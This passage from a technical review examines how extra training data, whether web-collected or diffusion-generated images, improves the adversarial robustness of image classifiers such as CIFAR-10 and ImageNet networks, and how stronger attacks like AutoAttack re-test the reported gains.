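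They tested all models with the same two attacks at 4/255, on a random 1,000 images per dataset. The last two columns average nine other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of cars, flowers and pets:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 48% | 23% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 57% | 24% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73% | 56% |

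ΔCLIP was far more robust on most datasets, with about the same average clean accuracy as the original CLIP. On Stanford Cars, its robust accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 12.7% for FARE. Some of the difference must come from ΔCLIP's larger network, its larger input images and the budget of 8/255 in its last training stage. But these are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, so most of it probably comes from adversarial training on varied data.

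Satellite images were the exception. On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP had 5.0% robust accuracy, below both TeCoA and FARE, and 37.8% clean accuracy, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP. Training on a billion web images evidently doesn't prepare a model equally well for every domain.

Comparing ΔCLIP with AdvXL also gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet's labels help at this scale. AdvXL's ViT-H, trained on the same web collection plus labelled ImageNet images, reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 69.8% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is about 10 points higher than that of ΔCLIP, which has a similar network. If ΔCLIP matched AdvXL's clean accuracy and kept its own ratio of robust to clean accuracy, its robust accuracy would be about 67%, so roughly 7 of the 10 points come from classifying clean images better.

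## Generated images in place of collected ones

Since Tiny Images was withdrawn, generative models have largely replaced web collections as the source of extra images for CIFAR-10. The most useful so far are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from images. They generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps.

Generators for CIFAR-10 are usually trained only on its 50,000 training images, yet a million pictures from such a generator raise robust accuracy by 6 to 9 points. This is puzzling because the pictures depend only on those images and some random numbers, so they can't contain facts about cats or trucks that the original images lacked.

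### Why a generator helps without outside information

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replace the web-collected images in robust self-training with generated ones. They train the generator on the same labelled images as the ordinary classifier, then use that classifier, which is 95.7% accurate, to pseudo-label a million generated images. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

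They argue that extra images have to be varied and also different from the training images. Ordinary augmentation fails on the second point. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images, and for 90% of the blends the most similar picture is a training image, rather than a test image or another blend. An ideal generator would produce pictures whose nearest neighbour is equally often a training image, a test image or another generated picture. Gowal and colleagues checked this for several generators, measuring similarity with the features of another network:

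| Generator | Nearest neighbour is a training image | ... a test image | ... another generated image | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 12% | 12% | 76% | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 15% | 15% | 70% | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28% | 27% | 45% | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 29% | 29% | 42% | 3.2 | 60.7% |

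The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, and lower scores are better. The same network trained without extra images had 54.4% robust accuracy.

The diffusion model gave the best result, although StyleGAN2 had a better FID. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised its training images, but the two models' neighbour shares are so close that memorisation can hardly explain the 2.5-point difference.

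The images in the first row come from a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of each class. They are only coloured blurs, yet a million of them raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. Ten runs without extra images varied by about 0.4 points, so a single gain of this size could be chance, but every share of blurs between 10% and 50% improved robust accuracy.

To explain this, Gowal and colleagues prove that a network of unlimited size can become as robust from training on generated images as from training on real ones if three conditions hold. The labeller must be right on all realistic images, the generator must not produce images that fool the labeller, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing. A network of limited size also needs the generated distribution to match the real one. The third condition is very weak, since even pure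 noise has a tiny chance of forming any given photograph. The theorem is therefore consistent with the gain from blurs but does not really explain it.

Generated images can help even when the labeller is far from perfect. With a labeller that was only 74.5% accurate, a million images from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy to 58.2%, providing more than half of the full gain.

### A bound from the distance between distributions

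The group had posted a first version of this work in March 2021 as *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). At about the same time, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, independently used diffusion images and worked out how much robustness an imperfect generator can cost. They define the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D, written Rob(h, D), as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that h misclassifies. If the real distribution D and the generated one D̃ have the same class proportions, then

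$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the *conditional Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the generated images of each class have to move for their distribution to match the real one. The bound holds because moving an image changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the distance moved.

The bound largely explains why training on generated images can work better than training on real ones. Training on 50,000 real images involves no distribution shift but leaves a large robust generalisation gap. Training on millions of generated images nearly closes that gap on new generated images, and the bound limits how much robustness is lost on real ones. The result is a net gain if the generated images are close enough to real ones. In one experiment, a small network trained only on a million images from a diffusion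 model had 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's real test images, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 real images.

Nobody can easily compute the conditional Wasserstein distance from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC:

1. Train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker may change both by up to ε.
2. Record how far its accuracy exceeds the 50% of a coin toss.
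3. Repeat for larger ε and add up the area under the curve.

If the two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make the network misclassify images, and the area is small. The attack is needed because without it even a four-layer network can distinguish every generator's output from real images almost perfectly.

They then trained networks on images from seven generators and ranked the generators by the resulting robust accuracy. Ranking them by ARC gave exactly the same order. Ranking them by FID did not, and it put StyleGAN ahead of the diffusion model, although training on StyleGAN's images gave only 45.0% robust accuracy. Seven ranks are very unlikely to match by chance, so ARC seems to measure something relevant. Their theorem supports ARC less than the experiment does, because it proves only that the true distance is at least four times ARC, so a generator with a small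 ARC could still be far from the real data.

### Why robust training gains more than ordinary training

Neither account explains why the same pictures do so little for ordinary classifiers. Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, add a mechanism for this. In linear regression, the best ordinary weights θ₀ depend only on how the target varies with the input. The best robust weights also depend on how the inputs themselves are distributed. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ they are

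$$\theta_\varepsilon=(I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends on the attack. If the coordinates are independent, each weight shrinks by the factor s²/(s² + λ), with s² the variance of that coordinate. For λ = 1, a coordinate with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 1 keeps half. Unlabelled inputs show what these variances are, which is useless for finding θ₀ but necessary for finding $\theta_\varepsilon$.

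Xing and colleagues also split the error of robust self-training into error from wrong pseudo-labels and error from the generator. As the attack grows stronger, the pseudo-label error becomes small compared with the error of adversarial training on the labelled data alone. The generator error has a random part, which vanishes as the number of images grows, and a systematic part, which vanishes only if the generator is perfect. This is why a poor generator helps only when its images get little weight, as with the Gaussian blurs.

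Their main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled images, but the CIFAR-10 generators are trained on those images. They argue that such a generator can still help if its design includes correct assumptions about what inputs look like, which adversarial training cannot use directly. The missing information would then come from the generator's designers. This seems the most convincing answer to the puzzle, though nobody has identified which assumptions of a diffusion model matter.

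### Generated against collected images

Several papers used the same large network design, with 70 layers and width 16, so their results on CIFAR-10 can stand side by side:

| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 67% |
| Selected Tiny Images | 91.1% | 65.9% | 72% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 86.9% | 63.6% | 73% |
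| 100 million from DDPM | 88.7% | 66.1% | 74% |
| 50 million from EDM | 93.3% | 70.7% | 76% |

The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. The best network of this design that used outside images scored 66.6%.

Training on the first diffusion images made predictions as stable as training on web images did, but improved clean accuracy much less. It took a hundred million of them to match the robust accuracy achieved with at most a million web images. EDM images removed the weakness in clean accuracy. The models in the last two rows also trained for much longer, so the images don't explain all of the improvement.

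A smaller network, with 28 layers and width 10, allows a comparison at similar numbers of images. The best recipe with selected web images had reached 62.8% on this network. With EDM's images, the network reached 62.8% from 500,000 images and 63.4% from a million. The recipes differ somewhat, but the two sources seem about equally useful for the same number of images. The generator's lasting advantage is that it can produce an unlimited number of them.

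Generated images helped less on other datasets, where the generator's training data mattered more. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the smaller network had 21.6% robust accuracy without extra images. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%, so most of the gain came from information outside TinyImageNet. On full ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from generated images, and Sehwag and colleagues gained 0.3 points on a shrunken version.

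### Amount, training time, quality and mix

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* varied these conditions one at a time, mostly on the smaller network. EDM can produce images of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label. For sets of up to a million images, the paper still used a classifier to score 5 million candidates, and the best fifth of each class went into the training set.

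All runs in the next table had the same length, 400 epochs of 50,000 images each:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

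Robust overfitting disappears at about half a million generated images, and adding more brings only small gains. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training must also contribute. Generated images filled 70% of each batch, so a run of 400 epochs used about 14 million of them and left most of a 50-million-image set unused.

A large set did help more with longer training. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%. Much of the benefit of generated data therefore comes from allowing longer training to improve robustness.

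The number of denoising steps controls image quality. Five steps gave crude pictures with an FID of 35.5, but even these raised robust accuracy to 57.8%. Ten steps lowered FID to 2.5 and gave 62.8%, and twenty lowered it to 1.8 and gave 63.4%. Further steps made both slightly worse. FID is therefore a fair guide to robust accuracy within one generator, but it again fails across kinds of generator. An EDM without class conditioning had a lower FID than the ten-step images, at 2.0, but reached only 62.5%, probably because its labels were less accurate.

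As generators improved, the original images became less important. The best batches contained 80% real images with Gaussian blurs, but only 20% to 30% with EDM. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested the full range on a vision transformer with 50 million EDM images, using a 40-step PGD attack:

| Share of generated images in each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
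|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Leaving out the real images altogether cost only 0.2 points. They still matter indirectly, because the generator learned from them.

The gain doesn't depend on the TRADES loss, which most of these experiments used. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a different training method and reports that 10 million EDM-generated images raised robust accuracy by about 9 points.

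### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* asks how far this approach can go. Its experiments covered networks of 6 to 316 million weights, sets of 5 to 100 million generated images and seven levels of image quality. To these results the paper fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{b}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{a}$$

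Here L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding weights shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. The last term is a floor that only better images can lower. The estimated floor is 0.56 for one of the best available generators and 0.48 for a perfect one.

The formula shows how to divide extra computation between the network and the training set. The two should grow at about the same rate if the images are good, but most of the computation should go into the network if they are very poor. By the formula, the network with 70.7% robust accuracy was too large for its data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.6%.

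The best network in the study reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It was trained on 500 million samples, drawn from CIFAR-10 and about 300 million different generated images. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network needed. The prediction is fragile because it extrapolates so far and because all the networks it is based on share one basic design. The more useful finding is that scale alone improves robustness very slowly.

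The human study offers an explanation for the ceiling. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning the images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the picture deceptive, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

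The people's average of 90.5% is based on the assumption that they would have correctly classified every image the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, not the people, so the figure doesn't measure human robustness. Its close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Even so, the invalid images are reason enough not to expect 100% robust accuracy at 8/255.

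### Using the generator's internal features

A diffusion model has to represent what an image shows in order to remove noise from it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use these internal features as well as the generated images. For each training image:

1. Add a little noise to the clean image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the features from a middle layer.
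2. Attack the image as usual and compute the classifier's own features for the attacked version.
3. Pass the classifier's features through a small extra network, which translates them into the format of the diffusion features.
4. Add a penalty to the TRADES loss that is lowest when the two sets of features point in the same direction.

After training, one discards the diffusion model and the extra network, so classifying an image takes no additional computation. As in FARE, the target comes from a frozen model's view of the clean image. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the results were:

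| Network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, width 10 | None | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 1 million | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 28 layers, width 10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 71.3% | 72.0% |

Huang and colleagues call the features and the images complementary, and using both worked best in every case. However, alignment added 2.4 points without generated images and only 0.6 to 0.7 with them. The features and images probably convey much of the same knowledge, perhaps because they come from the same model. Features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images lowered robust accuracy to 62.6% in the experiment with a million images, so learning to generate images seems to matter.

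On ImageNet, training started from DINOv3, a self-supervised network and successor to DINOv2. The budget was 4/255, and the generated set held 4 million images:

| Adversarial fine-tuning | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| ... with alignment | 51.8% | 53.0% |
| ... with generated images | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| ... with both | 56.4% | 55.5% |

Generated images added 3 to 5 points here, far more than in the 2021 experiments on ImageNet. Better generators and stronger starting networks may both have contributed. The best result on this dataset still comes from collected images. AdvXL reached 71.0% with a billion web pictures, though it also used a much larger network and far more computation.

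Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. Diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and networks trained on them concentrate the information they need in fewer directions of their feature space. This could mean that robust networks need more simple, typical examples. Huang and colleagues leave this idea for future work. It still has to account for the steady gains from lower FID within a single generator.

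### The best CIFAR-10 results

Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% robust and 95.8% clean accuracy under AutoAttack in 2025, using CIFAR-10 and the EDM images released two years earlier. The improvement came from the network and the length of training:

| Vision transformer | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| Large | 2,000 | 72.2% |
| Base | 6,000 | 72.5% |
| Large | 10,000 | 75.0% |

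If the largest run used the set of 50 million generated images, it went through each one about eight times. The final network came from the last epoch, without early stopping, so the repetition evidently did no serious harm.

The top entry in Bunzel's 2026 review of RobustBench scores slightly higher, at 75.3%. It is the network trained on 500 million samples with a filtering step, MeanSparse, added to its layers after training. Both leading results therefore depend on generated images and use no outside photographs.

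### Certified training

Generated images have also improved certified accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues repeated Carmon and colleagues' stability training with 10 million images from a diffusion model. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.2%, compared with 63.8% using Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 web images. Clean accuracy was about the same, at 80.4%.

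The generated set was twenty times as large, so this comparison doesn't show which kind of image is better. Certified accuracy also remains far below accuracy measured under attack. At the same budget of 2/255, Huang and colleagues report 88.4% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network of the same size, adversarially trained with 20 million generated images.

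## How much of the gain survives stronger tests

The 2019 papers mostly reported robust accuracy under gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps. These figures are only upper bounds, because a better attack can lower them. A comparison of two networks is therefore fair only if the attack comes about equally close to the true robust accuracy of both. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently.

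### From restarts to MultiTargeted

A 20-step attack searches from one starting point and can get stuck at an input that the network still classifies correctly. The simplest improvement is to restart the attack from other random points and count it as successful if any run succeeds. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a one-dimensional example to show why restarting can be inefficient.

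Suppose an input belongs to class 0 and the attacker may move it left or right by up to ε. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never above that of class 0, while moving left can raise the score of class 2 above it. An ordinary attack raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so from a random start it goes right half the time and fails. With two random starts, the probability of success is only 75%.

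Their attack, *MultiTargeted*, makes a separate search for each wrong class t and maximises

$$z_t - z_y$$

where $z_t$ and $z_y$ are the network's scores for class t and the correct class y. In the example, the search for class 2 always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier, one search per wrong class finds a successful change whenever one exists. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around each image, which probably explains why the attack works so well on them. On the published TRADES network, the scores were:

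| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, as on the TRADES leaderboard | 56.5% |
| Tuned PGD, 50 steps, 20 restarts | 54.1% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,000 steps, 180 restarts | 53.7% |
| MultiTargeted, same computation as the row above | 53.1% |

Targeted attacks are not always stronger. On a less linear MNIST network, PGD with many restarts reduced accuracy to 88.2%, slightly below the 88.4% under MultiTargeted.

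### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. They found weaknesses in two parts of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the loss. The loss can leave the attack without a gradient to follow. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its predictions, but the probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero.

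They therefore divide the difference between two scores by another difference, so that the scale cancels out. The targeted version of this *difference of logits ratio* (DLR) is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. AutoAttack then runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, for 100 steps. The step size starts at 2ε. When progress stalls, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
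2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses only the network's output scores. It can succeed where misleading gradients defeat the other three.

Each attack runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Using different attacks matters because a single attack sometimes fails badly. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.7% robust accuracy under the first attack but 40.2% under all four.

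Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks from published papers and got a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one. For 13 networks the score fell by more than 10 points, and for one CIFAR-10 defence it fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

For one MNIST network built for certification, a proof limits how far off AutoAttack can be. The network scored 94.0% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 93.3%, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most about 0.6 points. The error can be much larger for unusual designs. The RobustBench leaderboard, in a copy kept by Carlini, includes a CIFAR-10 network that adds an extra component to one trained with web images. It scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, which gave a warning that the result might be unreliable. Adding attacked images made against the network without the extra component lowered the score to 64.2%.

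### The re-tested scores

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for the main CIFAR-10 networks of 2019, with three baselines that used no extra data. The "single attack" is the first of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Network | Extra data | Published | Single attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | None | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | None | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
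| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | None | 58.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet pre-training | 57.4% | 57.2% | 54.9% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 200,000 web images | 56.3% | 60.2% | 56.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 web images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% |

(The attack on TRADES used a budget of 0.031, which is very slightly below 8/255.)

None of the networks trained with extra data collapsed. Carmon and colleagues' network lost 3 points compared with its published score, about as much as TRADES. It led TRADES by nearly 6.5 points under both the single attack and AutoAttack, so this gain doesn't depend on a weak test. Uesato and colleagues' published score hardly fell because they had already used the MultiTargeted attack. Their lead over TRADES shrank from 4.9 points under the single attack to slightly less than 3 under AutoAttack.

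By late 2020, researchers were using these stronger tests from the start. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reported 65.87% robust accuracy for its best network trained with web images, and Croce and colleagues measured 65.88%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reported 66.56% for its best network, and Croce and colleagues measured 66.58%.

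### A gain that nearly disappeared

The choice of attack matters most when Uesato and colleagues' 34-layer network is compared with TRADES, which has the same depth:

| 34-layer network | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Uesato and colleagues, no web images | 52.9% | 47.1% | 5.8 points |
| TRADES, no web images | 57.1% | 52.6% | 4.5 points |
| UAT++, 200,000 web images | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 points |

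The network trained with web images leads TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The comparison slightly favours TRADES, because Uesato and colleagues' networks have a width of 8 instead of 10 and so only about two thirds as many weights.

The web images are probably not the main reason for the large loss. Uesato and colleagues' network without web images also lost 5.8 points, while the network Mądry and colleagues released lost only 2.5. Uesato and colleagues trained both of their networks against an untargeted attack that pushes images towards the strongest wrong class, which may have made the networks especially good at resisting that kind of attack. Carmon and colleagues used a different training loss and more web images, and their network shows no such weakness.

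Against Uesato and colleagues' baseline, the gain is 9.3 points under the 20-step attack and still 6.3 under MultiTargeted. But this baseline lacks the stability penalty that UAT++ and TRADES have, so part of the 6.3 points must come from the loss. The experiment therefore doesn't measure exactly how much the unlabelled images contribute.

The larger gain, 3.72 points over TRADES under MultiTargeted, required a 106-layer network. This network scored 63.7% under the 20-step attack, 61.1% under 200 steps with 20 restarts, and 56.3% under MultiTargeted. The extra steps and restarts therefore accounted for only about a third of the total drop. The network scored 64.9% under an attack that doesn't use gradients, which gives no sign that misleading gradients were protecting it. The paper doesn't include a 106-layer network trained without web images, so its results don't separate the effect of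 the images from that of depth.

### Pre-training under many restarts

Hendrycks and colleagues report that increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered their pre-trained network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 of the test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from trying new starting points.

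AutoAttack's 54.9% on all 10,000 test images is 2 points higher than Mosbach's score on 1,000 images, but AutoAttack isn't necessarily the weaker attack. A score from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Mosbach's sample may have been harder than average. Uesato and colleagues also found targeted attacks more effective than 1,000 restarts on their own network.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the 52.9% with a baseline of 45.8% that was measured under a weaker attack, and still find a gain of 7.1 points. When both networks are tested with AutoAttack, the pre-trained network leads Mądry and colleagues' by 10.9 points, close to the 11.6 first published. The gain therefore survives the stronger test, but it shrinks to 1.5 points against a better baseline, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network.

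On CIFAR-100, pre-training appears to do far better, with 28.4% accuracy under AutoAttack against 19.0% for Rice and colleagues. This comparison is doubtful because the single attack lowers the 28.1% that Rice and colleagues had published to 20.6%, yet it lowers the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network by only 1 point. A likely explanation is that Croce and Hein received a CIFAR-100 network from the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in.

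### What the gains are worth with equal tests

Among the 2019 methods, the gain from selected web images is the best established. In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained each network with and without these images. Adding them raised robust accuracy under strong attacks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the network and training recipe.

A better training method can reduce this gain. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes two networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The one trained without extra images reached 56.2%, and the one trained with them reached 60.0%, a gain of 3.9 points, though the second network was slightly shallower. A gain of about 4 to 9 points from selected web images therefore seems reasonable on CIFAR-10. The gains of 6 to 9 points from a million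 generated images were also measured with AutoAttack or similar attacks.

The smaller gains are less certain. Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet adds 1.5 to 2 points to the stronger baselines, but the networks being compared differ in size. Chen, Liu and colleagues' self-supervised pre-training does worse, since Croce and colleagues list 51.6% for a combination of three networks trained this way. That is below TRADES alone, although the TRADES network has a different design.

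Deng and colleagues reported 58.8% for Cheap-10, the Bing collection. Their training followed Carmon and colleagues', so AutoAttack would probably lower that figure by about 3 points too, leaving a lead of 2 to 3 points over TRADES.

### Other norms and larger budgets

The RobustBench leaderboards for adversarial attacks test each network against the kind of perturbation used in its training, so a high rank is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds. For example, training with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value covers every change with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.031, but the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single pixel value by half its range, far more than the 8/255 allowed in training.

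AdvXL provides the best evidence that gains carry over between norms. Its lead over the best earlier ImageNet network was slightly larger under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits than under the per-pixel limit used in training. AdvXL is also a larger network, so we can't attribute the whole lead to the data.

Uesato and colleagues ran a few short ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. At a radius of 0.435, adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 66.3%, compared with 70.3% when the images had true labels. At a radius of 0.87, it rose from 32.7% to 55.2%. They don't say whether they also used the ℓ2 limit in training, so the tests show that the method works for another norm, but not necessarily that robustness learned under one norm transfers to another.

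Robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every smaller change, but some protection remains beyond the budget used in training. When tested at 4/255, the version of FARE trained at 2/255 had nearly two thirds of the robust accuracy of the version trained at 4/255. Both versions used the same data, so the comparison doesn't show whether extra images help beyond the trained budget.

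### Corruptions and new kinds of images

*Common corruptions* are visible changes such as noise, blur and fog. No attacker chooses them, so the score is the average accuracy over many types and strengths. RobustBench lists the same network design with and without extra images, alongside a smaller, ordinarily trained network:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Corrupted as a share of clean |
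|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 94.8% | 73.5% | 78% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | No | 85.3% | 76.4% | 90% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | Yes | 91.1% | 81.8% | 90% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 length 0.5 | No | 90.9% | 84.9% | 93% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 length 0.5 | Yes | 94.7% | 87.7% | 93% |

Extra images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5.5 points with the per-pixel limit and 2.8 points with the ℓ2 limit. The last column hardly changes, so nearly all of this gain comes from better clean accuracy. But under adversarial attacks, the extra images also made predictions more stable.

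Extra training images are not the best way to improve robustness to corruptions either. NoisyMix, which combines data augmentation with random noise, reaches 92.8% accuracy on corrupted images with a much smaller network and no extra images.

The averages also obscure some bad failures. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and 31.1% for Carmon and colleagues' network, which was trained with extra images. Two adversarially trained networks without extra images scored 22.0% (Rice and colleagues') and 38.8%, so extra data don't reliably help in heavy fog.

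Natural distribution shift, where new photographs differ from the training images without anyone altering them, is harder to assess. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 results for ΔCLIP, whose robustness carried over to most datasets it had not trained on, but not to satellite images. Gains from even a very large web collection may therefore not extend to every kind of image.

Most of the evidence on extra data comes from 32-by-32 images and a single budget of 8/255. Of the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main table, 33 classify CIFAR-10 and only two classify ImageNet. Results are less favourable even on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size. Bunzel finds that robust networks there remain further behind ordinary ones in clean accuracy than on CIFAR-10. AdvXL's large gains on ImageNet suggest that extra data also helps with larger images, but they were measured at a budget of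 4/255 and required far more data and computation than any of the CIFAR-10 experiments.
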